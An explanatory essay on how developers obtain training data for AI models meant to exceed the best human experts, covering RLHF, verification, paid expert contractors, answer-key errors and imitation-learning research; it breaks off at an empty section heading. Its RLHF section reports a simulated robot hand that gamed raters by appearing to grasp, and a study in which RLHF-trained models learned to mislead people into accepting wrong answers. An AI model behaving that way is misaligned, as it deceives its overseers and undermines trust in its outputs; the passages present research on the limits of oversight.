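# Collecting training data for AI models meant to surpass the best human experts

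## Why does training data become a problem at the level of the best experts?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities from training, which automatically adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to fit data better. People have supplied most of that data, by writing the text that models learn from and by judging which of a model's answers are good. This works well while the people know more than the model. It becomes difficult when developers want a model that does better mathematics than a winner of the Fields Medal (the subject's best-known prize) or better chemistry than a Nobel laureate. Very few people can produce work at that standard, and not many more can tell whether work meets it.

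### How a language model learns

In the first stage of training, a model predicts what comes next in a stretch of existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually followed more likely. This stage needs enormous quantities of text, but nobody has to label it. *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem* (Rodchenko, Noy and Scherrer, 2025) points out that most scaling laws (formulas for how a model improves with more data and computing power) assume an endless supply of quality data, while the supply of human-written text is finite. The shortage is much worse at the top of a field. The web has many explanations of calculus, but a specialised research question may have only a handful of papers behind it, and no existing text contains the answer to an unsolved problem.

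The model usually learns next by imitating demonstrations. A demonstration is an example of good behaviour, usually written by a person, such as a question with a good answer or a faulty program with its repair. Imitation needs far less text than prediction, but it needs people who can do the task themselves and have the time to write out how.

In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts. Each attempt receives a number, the reward, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely in future. In symbols, the procedure searches for the model settings θ that maximise the average reward

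E[R(q, a)]

over tasks q and the model's own answers a. Nobody has to write a good answer for this to work. Somebody does have to supply R, a way of scoring answers, and whatever does the scoring goes by the name of verifier. It can be a person reading each answer. It can also be a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs a piece of code against tests, in which case the reward is "verifiable". Or it can be another model. As Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, observe, even the automatic versions usually keep some human work inside them, since a person often wrote the known solution or the tests.

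With reinforcement learning, a model can write as much new material as the available computing power allows, and the hard part is sorting the good from the bad. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that the "data wall" is really a shortage of trustworthy reward, not of text. That seems right for mathematics and programming, where Rodchenko and colleagues credit machine-written data with some of the recent gains. They doubt that it can replace human data in most other domains, because many real-world details are hard to simulate and to check automatically.

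### Writing and checking

Experts both write training material and check material written by other people or by models. A mathematician can often check a proof line by line even if they would never have found it themselves. As the material gets harder, people who can write it therefore become scarce sooner than people who can check it.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments he and others ran at OpenAI, Jan Leike (2024) said that human demonstrations get a model to one level of capability. Human evaluation should get it to a higher level, because evaluating is easier than producing, and help from AI assistants might raise the level again. But human evaluation has a limit too. When researchers want better labels than their ordinary raters can give, they pay someone more expert, and Leike expects that at some point they won't be able to find anyone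 more expert.

Factoring shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check one. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order will rule out twenty-two before reaching 83. If they are told the answer is 83 × 97, they can confirm it with one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can take computers years, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second.

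Researchers use the term generation–verification gap for the difference between how well a model can check answers and how well it can produce them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives an exact version. Let Acc_gen be the chance that a single attempt by the model is correct. Now let the model make n attempts at the same problem, let some selection rule pick one of them, and let Acc_ver be the chance that the picked answer is correct. The gap is positive when

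Acc_ver > Acc_gen.

Suppose a model gets 30% of problems right on a single try, but when it makes eight tries and picks one answer, it picks a correct one on 50% of problems. The gap is then 20 percentage points, and training that rewards the picked answers should raise the single-try score toward 50%. If all eight tries are wrong, however, no selection rule can help, so this kind of checking can only strengthen what the model already gets right some of the time.

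The idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one is older than language models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces it to the psychology of memory, where people recognise a fact more easily than they recall it, and to the distinction in computer science between finding a solution and checking one. The size of the gap depends heavily on the task, and some tasks have no gap at all. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. He also gives examples where checking can take longer, such as fact-checking an essay, or finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli benefits the general population, which would take years even though anyone can propose the diet in seconds. *The Future of Facts* also cites work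 by West and colleagues in which models were better at generating than at checking, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. Grading a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and with a thorough set of tests, nobody has to read a program closely to find out whether it works. At the frontier, writing an answer key still requires someone who has already solved the problem, while writing tests often requires only someone who knows what a solution has to do, even if they have no idea how to build one.

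### Four targets

Phrases such as "superhuman" or "beyond the best experts" cover at least four separate aims:

- doing better than a typical expert
- doing better than the best expert in one field
- doing better than all experts pooled together
- being correct where no expert knows the answer

A 2025 competition shows how far apart the scores of the average team, the best team and all teams combined can be. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the event, which the research organisation Epoch AI held at MIT for about forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject specialists in eight teams. They had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with known answers. The average team solved 19%, and most teams scored between 13% and 26%. Combined, the teams solved 35%, counting every question that at least one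 team solved. o4-mini, an OpenAI model of that time, scored 22%, which was slightly above the average team, below the best team and well below the combined score. It solved no question that all eight teams had missed.

These figures are out of date as a measure of AI, and they were rough even at the time. The model's 22% came from five correct answers, which Epoch AI treated as roughly level with the average team, and the participants were strong but not the world's leading mathematicians. The pooled figure also gives the humans about eight tries to the model's one. Still, the same score would have supported "better than experts" or "not yet better than experts", depending on which experts one meant.

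The aims differ just as much in the data they need. To beat a typical expert, a developer can hire better experts, who can still write and check the data. AI has already largely passed typical experts on short, text-only questions that are easy to grade. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares the old recipe for tests obsolete. That recipe used questions of this kind that experts could answer within hours and AI could not. The paper's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that no longer separates the leading models.

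Training data is harder to collect for a model meant to beat the best expert in one field, because nobody can write demonstrations above that expert's level. The expert, and perhaps a few dozen colleagues, may still be able to check an answer that none of them could have found, so a developer who wants to surpass the expert has to rely on their checking.

Beating all experts pooled mostly requires breadth. The problems in FrontierMath range from number theory to differential geometry, and no single mathematician knows the frontier of all these fields. Each specialist can write and check answers in their own area, and a model can learn from all of them. When an answer draws on several areas, specialists can each check their part, but possibly nobody can check the whole answer.

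When no expert knows the answer to a problem, there is no answer key, so graders have to check whether a proposed solution has the properties that a correct answer must have. By the end of 2025, AI systems were already solving problems designed so that only top human experts could solve them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement of a new set of problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that a verifier program accepts or rejects each proposed solution to these new problems, and a mathematician then confirms an accepted solution before it counts toward the main score. This can only work for problems where a program can check a solution without being given the answer, as multiplying two proposed factors of 8,051 shows whether they are correct.

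### What human ratings can reward

The usual way of turning human checking into a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps. First, people evaluate the model's outputs, for example by choosing which of two answers they prefer. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict those evaluations. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model predicts people will rate highly. The method relies on people finding it easier to identify good behaviour than to demonstrate it, which is why it can take a model past the level of the demonstrations it was first trained on.

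However, the method rewards the raters' approval. Suppose a model writes four proofs of the same statement, one correct and three with an error too subtle for the raters to see, and all four get a mark of 1. In group relative policy optimization, a widely used training method that Yang and colleagues describe, the push each attempt receives depends on its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread of the rewards. Here every attempt has the average reward, so the correct proof gets no push and the model learns nothing from having found it. If instead one of the flawed proofs reads more smoothly and gets a 1 while the other three proofs get a 0, the smooth one receives a push of about +1.7 and the correct one about −0.6, so training makes the correct proof less likely.

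Averaging the judgments of many raters removes random mistakes if those mistakes are independent, but Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can be correlated across raters. Adding more raters doesn't help catch an error that none of them can see. They class poor human evaluation of hard tasks as a fundamental problem, meaning one that better practice within RLHF cannot fully solve. They cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. In another of their examples, raters watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same on the screen as reaching for it.

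In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in language models. They trained models with standard RLHF, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. After training, the models' answers convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. These people were not leading experts and had little time, and more time would presumably have reduced the effect. But a leading expert judging work well above their own level is in a similar position, and the summary study suggests that more time alone does not solve the problem.

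These problems don't set a hard limit on what a model trained with human ratings can do. A model might learn from tasks that people can judge and apply the skill to tasks they can't, a possibility Leike proposes to test by experiment. People can also get help with judging. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. In its experiment, people who could consult an unreliable chatbot answered questions substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did unaided. The researchers could establish this because they already had the correct answers, which are missing at the limits of expert knowledge.

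The limit comes from using human approval as the reward, and reinforcement learning works equally well with a reward from another source. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that by late 2026 AI had settled famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids and the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took up more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). That is far too many for a human referee, but programs could check every step, so AI has already got past the difficulty in some areas.

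## How far can paid experts carry the data?

AI companies still get much of their hardest training data by paying subject experts, usually through firms that recruit them as contractors. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes one of the largest of these firms, Mercor, which started in San Francisco in 2023. By February 2026, Mercor was paying around 30,000 contractors by the hour, including lawyers, doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths, to make models better at the contractors' own professions. Its clients were often OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

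### What experts sell

The simplest data an expert can write is a problem with its answer. During training, a program checks each of the model's attempts against that answer, so the model can try the problem thousands of times without taking more of the expert's time. A worked solution costs more because the expert has to write out every step, but the model can imitate those steps.

Much professional work has no single right answer. Mercor's contractors evaluate AI systems on small tasks such as writing a financial memo or drafting a legal brief (Fortune, 2026). For tasks like these, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. A rubric for a legal brief might award points for citing the controlling statute and addressing the other side's best argument, and deduct points for inventing a case. Advisor Perspectives compares this work to designing the bar exam.

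AI companies also buy simulated workplaces in which models learn to use software. According to Palazzolo, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, they pay startups to build copies of popular applications such as Salesforce and Excel. Copies are better for training than the real applications because a model makes a huge number of attempts, and the bad ones could put errors in a company's live customer records. After each attempt, a program can check the result, for example whether the right invoice ended up in the right account, and the developer can reset the copy to the same starting point. Experts decide which tasks are realistic and what counts as finishing one.

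Turing, another supplier, advertises ready-made packs of this material, such as "HLE++" and "Advanced Reasoning Rubrics", and recommends them for both testing and training models.

None of these products stays useful for long. A model trained with group relative policy optimization learns nothing from a problem it always gets right or always gets wrong, so a useful problem must be one the current model solves some of the time. As models improve, a problem set that was the right difficulty in spring may be too easy by autumn, and the developer has to ask the experts for harder problems.

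### Pay, workforce and valuations

Fortune reported that pay in Mercor's job postings in January 2026 ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 an hour for finance experts. The company's website listed average pay of $86 an hour and total payments of about $2 million a day. A few people earn far more, up to the $1,000 an hour in the title of the Advisor Perspectives column.

Investors expect the demand to last. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced in November that Mercor, which he runs, had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, twice the figure Advisor Perspectives gave in February. The Advisor Perspectives column also listed Surge AI at $25 billion, based on a 2025 valuation, and Turing at $2.2 billion. Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel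 AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Palazzolo reported that Fleet, a two-year-old startup that sells simulated workplaces, was negotiating a valuation of around $750 million. Scale AI, one of the older suppliers, sold a 49% stake to Meta for about $14.3 billion in June 2025, which implies a value of roughly $29 billion.

The size of the workforce is harder to establish. Foody puts Mercor's network at over five million experts and describes them all as paid for training AI. Split among five million people, the $2 million a day that Mercor was paying in January would have come to 40 cents each per day. Unless payments have since grown enormously, most of them have presumably only signed up or worked now and then. At $86 an hour, $2 million pays for about 23,000 hours a day, or roughly three-quarters of an hour for each of the 30,000 hourly contractors, so even they must mostly work part-time.

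Foody's announcement also shows where the business is heading. He says the United States has more than 800 distinct occupations, each with workflows on which nobody has yet evaluated a model, and Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of workplace applications. Most of this work extends AI to more professions. It should help a model do better than a typical expert, and perhaps cover more fields than any group of experts, but accounting tasks won't teach a model to do better mathematics than a Fields Medalist.

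Some smaller firms recruit experts closer to the top of their fields. Park and Ustelbay's startup, described in *hillclimb* and sharing that name, hires medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, top-50 finishers in the Putnam (a North American competition for undergraduates) and specialists in the proof language Lean. They design training environments for AI companies. Hillclimb also worked with the AI developer Nous Research on a model for mathematics competitions, and negotiated co-authorship for its mathematicians.

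Such people are rare, but far more common than the leading researchers. The olympiad alone awards roughly 300 medals a year, but they go to school pupils for solving problems whose answers the organisers already know. Many medalists go on to do research, but a medal is not evidence that someone can judge research.

Park and Ustelbay argue that if AI reflects the intelligence of the people who shape its training data, progress now requires the smartest people on the planet. Their argument is most convincing for worked solutions, which the model imitates. It is weaker for tasks that a program can score, since people can write tests for work they couldn't do themselves.

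### Two million hours

A rough calculation shows where the scarcity lies. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 new research-level problems with answers, and an expert needs 20 hours to think of each problem, solve it and write it up. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The total is

100,000 × 20 = 2,000,000 hours,

or 1,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

Two million hours of ordinary professional expertise is affordable. It would cost $172 million at Mercor's average rate. The company's contractors would work that many hours in under three months at the pace implied by its payments in January 2026.

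The International Mathematical Union awards at most four Fields Medals every four years, and only about fifty medalists are alive. If they wrote all the problems, each would have to write 2,000, which would take 20 years of full-time work. Higher pay might persuade a few to spend a month on it, but it can't increase the number of medalists, and they would have less time for the research that makes their judgement valuable.

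How much data paid experts can supply depends mostly on how skilled the developer needs them to be. If 5,000 mathematicians could write suitable problems, each would have to work 400 hours, or ten weeks full-time, which would be a large but feasible project. So paid experts can plausibly supply large quantities of data at the level of a good research mathematician. The best few dozen people in a field can supply hundreds or perhaps thousands of items, which is enough for a demanding test but probably too few to be the main source of training data.

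### How often the experts are wrong

Contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives, so outsiders can't measure how many of the problems contractors sell have wrong answers. The best available evidence comes from public collections of test questions, which experts wrote in much the same way.

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers built the graduate-level science test mentioned earlier. They hired people who had or were pursuing a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry to write difficult multiple-choice questions. An expert in the same field tried each question and gave feedback, the writer revised it, and another expert tried the new version. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with full access to the web. Writers earned bonuses when the experts chose the intended answer and the outsiders didn't, which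 gave them a reason to write questions that were both hard and clear.

The main set contains 448 questions. The outsiders got 34% right, although they spent more than half an hour on a typical question and could have got 25% by guessing. The experts in the right field got 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised when they saw the writer's explanation. On about a quarter of the questions, a qualified expert neither gave the writer's answer nor clearly recognised having made a mistake. Either the writer or the expert could be wrong in these cases, so the opinion of one more expert didn't settle the matter. The researchers also selected a smaller set of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond, mainly from those that both experts had answered correctly. This stricter standard excluded more than half of the main set.

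Humanity's Last Exam aimed higher and covered far more subjects. Phan and colleagues (2025) built it for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, using questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Several leading models tried each question first, and only questions they failed to answer correctly went to human reviewers. Of more than 70,000 attempted submissions, about 13,000 passed this filter. Expert reviewers and the organisers then reduced these to a final set of 2,500. Reviewers did not have to check a question's full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

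In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human experts and an AI system that searches the scientific literature, it concluded that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 4 percentage points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each of which lasted around a millisecond, and theory predicts that it would be a solid at room temperature. In a review by the exam's makers, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% across all subjects. The two groups may have counted errors differently, which could explain part of the difference, but even the lower figure is high for an answer key.

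The filter probably made the problem worse, because a model that gives the true answer to a question with a wrong answer key is counted as having failed. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. If the models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, 190 sound questions survive the filter, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. If stronger models answer 95% of the sound questions correctly, only about 48 of those survive, and about half of the remaining questions have wrong keys. These numbers are again only an illustration, but the same thing happens to anyone who buys training problems because their current model fails on them.

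The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, two-fifths of the original number. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, adopted it in October 2026.

FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems from the earlier comparison between teams and models, had a lower error rate at first. Glazer, Erdil and colleagues (2024) created it with more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem needed a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program could check and nobody was likely to guess. At least one other mathematician reviewed each problem without knowing who had written it. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about one problem in 20 needed a correction. The sample was small, so the true rate could have been noticeably higher. Still, error rates are plausibly lower in mathematics than in biology,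 because a mathematical answer follows from the question alone, while an answer in biology may depend on experimental conditions that the question leaves out or on findings that later work overturns.

OpenAI paid for much of this work. It commissioned 300 of the problems and received the statements and solutions for all but about 50, which Epoch AI withheld for independent tests. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. For an even harder tier, Epoch AI invited 30 mathematicians to a meeting in Berkeley in May 2025. Lyndie Chiou (2025) reported in *Inside the Secret Meeting Where Mathematicians Struggled to Outsmart AI* that participants could earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve, and that they found ten in a weekend.

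At that price, 100,000 problems would cost $750 million, the amount Mercor raised in November 2026. A developer could afford that, but at ten problems a weekend, the work would take 10,000 such meetings. New problems would also now have to challenge models far better than o4-mini.

Some errors in an answer key do more damage in training than others. A typing error is fairly harmless. If none of the model's attempts match it, they all get a reward of zero, and the question only wastes computing time. A plausible mistake, such as a misconception that experts share with the model, does more harm. When the model sometimes makes the same mistake, training rewards it and discourages the correct answer.

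Careful checking helps, but it takes more time from the same scarce experts. If two more experts each spent five hours on each of the 100,000 problems, the project would need another million hours. Using models to help with the checking can reduce this time. FutureHouse used its literature-search system to look for conflicting evidence, so the human experts only had to weigh what it found.

### Experts at work

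Companies also have access to expert work that they neither commissioned nor paid for. Scientists and mathematicians, often as paying customers, use AI products in their research. They type in unpublished drafts, reject bad suggestions, correct errors and say when an argument finally works. A published paper leaves out nearly all of this. In principle, a developer could turn the corrections into demonstrations and the expert's acceptance of an answer into a reward.

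Whether a company may train on a session depends on the account type and settings. According to Popular AI (2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*), OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, unless the user opts out. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business products or API.

A dispute in September 2026 showed how little an expert can find out about what happens next. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, had spent almost a year on problems in fluid motion with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They used Claude and Codex heavily. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) dates their breakthrough to 15 August. In early September they learned that an OpenAI team was working on a related problem with a similar approach. That team's system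 later settled the Navier–Stokes problem itself.

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on his Codex sessions or had access to them, because he and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex. By his account, which Willison quotes, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and when he asked again about training, he got no answer. Scientific American reported that he had thought the sessions were private. He published his account late on 7 September, along with his and Alpöge's results.

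OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) appeared the next day. It denies that the researchers or their AI agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, or that anyone accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI's products is unlikely to have helped improve the company's models, but adds that "we cannot rule out" the possibility.

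The denial and the admission are compatible. When a system looks up a document while working on a problem, it leaves a record of what it opened. Training instead changes the model's internal numbers slightly in response to each piece of text, and afterwards nobody can identify which numbers a particular draft changed. If the company has also removed the link between the text and the user's account, it can't search its training data for that user's name and would have to search for the mathematics instead.

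There is no evidence that the sessions contributed to OpenAI's result, and Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether they did, as Popular AI notes. The timing leaves the possibility open, because the model had been in training since 28 August and the team switched to a further-trained version during the work. But there are good alternative explanations for the similar approach. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI also points out that the proofs differ significantly and that the two teams proved different results about the Euler equations, a simpler version of the problem without viscosity.

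A rumour also helped OpenAI, which launched its effort on 1 September after hearing that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Willison suggests that knowing an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to trigger millions of dollars of spending on AI to solve the problem first. He estimates that the output of OpenAI's agents across all the problems they tried would cost about $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The same sum would pay for around 174,000 hours of work by Mercor's contractors at their average rate.

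Willison also complains that AI companies don't explain what they mean by using customers' data to "improve" their models. This could cover anything from counting how often users reject an answer to training directly on their drafts. Experts with valuable unpublished ideas therefore have a reason to opt out, or to keep their best ideas away from AI products. If many did, companies would lose the sessions that contain the newest work.

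### When experts can't supply the answers

Experts can still pose problems they can't solve, and this takes much less of their time. Suppose 18 of the 20 hours per problem in the earlier calculation go into finding and writing up the answer. Posing 100,000 problems without answers would then take 200,000 hours, or 100 working years. Fifty Fields Medalists would each have to work two years instead of twenty. That is still too much to ask, but a few thousand well-chosen problems would take each of them only a few weeks.

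When there is no answer key, experts also have to define what would count as a solution. The Navier–Stokes problem had such criteria decades before it was solved. Charles Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton, wrote the official description for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize. He set out four precise statements, labelled A to D, and proving any one would settle the problem. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, and the successful group proved C and D.

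Outside mathematics, criteria often depend on facts that a model can't infer, however capable it is. Foody distinguishes between knowing how people do a task and knowing how a specific company does it, under its own systems, policies and standards. A model might be better at contract law than anyone at a law firm and still lack information about which risks the firm's clients will accept. People at the firm will have to supply that information for as long as its clients' wishes matter. Demand for experts in this kind of work will probably continue after models surpass them in skill.

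Experts also contribute taste, a sense of which questions and approaches deserve years of work. Quanta Magazine reported that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy departed radically from the methods most mathematicians were using, and Fefferman called the two the heroes of the story. OpenAI's staff made smaller choices of this kind when they gave the agents some easier problems too, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after they had succeeded with the Euler equations, and passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another.

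Taste, the sense of which approaches are promising, is much harder to buy than problems or criteria. Contractors can't easily put it in a rubric, since good mathematicians disagree about it and it can take years to find out who was right. Published papers preserve some of it, because they show what people chose to work on, but they rarely mention the approaches people considered and dropped. Working sessions with an AI product do contain those decisions, so the sessions may be worth more to a developer than the answers they produce.

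## Can a model trained only on human work exceed the people who produced it?

Paid experts can supply plenty of data at the level of a good researcher but very little above it. This would matter less if a model could surpass the experts by imitating their work. The cleanest evidence on whether it can comes from models trained only by imitation. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the question, because the models behind them also learned from rewards. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, doesn't settle it either, because it learned from human games and then from playing against itself.

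### The argument for a ceiling

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, argues that a model imitating a demonstrator "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". The model learns to reproduce the expert's steps, including the mistakes, and nothing in the training favours a step the expert would never have taken.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this. Suppose k experts answer the same kinds of question, and each writes an equal share of the training data. Let f_i(y|x) be the chance that expert i gives answer y to question x. A perfect imitator of the whole collection gives each answer with the average probability

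f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · [f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)].

If a model answers each question by imitating an expert picked at random, its score will on average be the mean of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. If three experts are right on 50%, 60% and 70% of questions, the model will be right on about 60%.

The proof assumes that the model gives each answer as often as the people it learned from did. A developer can change those frequencies after training, without any new data.

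### Chess players below a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from the chess site Lichess. They trained three transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, all amateur levels. The models were given each game as a line of text listing the moves, without the rules or a view of the board. To get a rating, each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

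The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, so they played better than anyone whose games they had learned from. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks its less likely options. At temperature 1, the model picks each option with the probability it learned. At a temperature τ below 1, it uses probabilities proportional to

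p^(1/τ),

which favours the likeliest option. Imagine a position where 40% of players find the best move, while 30% make one blunder and 30% make another. At temperature 1, a model that imitates them blunders 60% of the time. At 0.1 it plays the best move about 90% of the time, and at 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, it practically always does. Low temperature therefore acts as a vote among the players. Nobody has to collect the votes, because the learned probabilities already record how many players chose each move.

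Most of the benefit came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move. For the model with the 1000 cap, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment. They blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of the blunders.

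This may also explain why the highest cap failed. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. The stronger players mostly share the same weaknesses. Consistent with this, players' choices in common positions varied less as the cap rose. Three models are not much evidence, and the measure of variety left out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. But if the explanation is right, voting helps least with the best experts, because they make the fewest random mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

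### A vote of 101 experts

Suppose 101 experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(101, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k experts are right. If each expert is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

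On a question that most experts get wrong, a model that imitates them at low temperature does much worse than a randomly chosen expert. Such questions matter a lot for a model meant to surpass Nobel laureates, because some laureates won the prize for showing that most of their colleagues were wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was responsible, and received the Nobel Prize in 2005. A model trained on the medical writing of 1980 and run at low temperature would have given the majority's answer. At temperature 1, a model gives a minority's answer some of the time, which is useful if there is another way to recognise that the answer is right.

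When experts give many different answers, a model can learn the correct one if it is more common than any other, even if most of the experts are wrong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places, so that the model couldn't already know the facts. Each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned from their writing and then completed over 80% of the facts correctly. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 were split among many different errors.

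Experts share textbooks, teachers and methods, so their errors are often correlated, as raters' errors are in RLHF. Suppose 101 experts share the same misconceptions on 10% of questions, and each is independently right two-thirds of the time on the rest. Each expert is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right on about 90% of questions, compared with 98% if all their errors were independent. A developer who wants to benefit from voting should therefore look for experts trained in different traditions, even if some are slightly weaker.

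### Specialists and combined knowledge

Abreu and colleagues call the removal of scattered errors "skill denoising" and describe two other ways for a model to surpass the people it imitates. In "skill selection", the model answers each question as the relevant specialist would. In "skill generalization", it combines knowledge from several specialists to answer a question that none of them could.

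Selection works because people write more about what they know. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own subject and 10% of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both subjects equally, each scores 50%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates this text is right

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

of the time, even at temperature 1. It beats both of them because the earlier proof assumed that everyone writes equally about everything. If they do write equally about both subjects, the model scores 50%. If each writes mostly about the other's subject, it scores 26%.

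In the experiment on selection, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. In practice, the people who write most about a subject aren't always the best informed. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, notes that a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. Selection can give a model broader knowledge than any human, but on a single question it only brings the model up to the level of the best person who wrote about it.

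A model can also go beyond individual experts by combining what they know. Suppose one expert knows which company a woman works for, and another knows which city that company is based in. Neither can say which city her employer is based in, but a model that has learned from both might. To test this, Abreu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, a model with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on single facts plus 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. The model recalled single facts almost perfectly. On two-step questions that no single expert could answer, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised the score to 37%.

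When the model wrote out the intermediate step, the name of the company, it scored over 60%. Each step was then a question that one of the experts could answer, so the model only had to select the right expert twice. Current models usually reason in writing before they answer, so the 60% result is more relevant to them than the 34%. But the simulated experts already knew every fact and every type of connection the model needed. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", which means finding a skill that nobody had.

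### Tycho Brahe's tables

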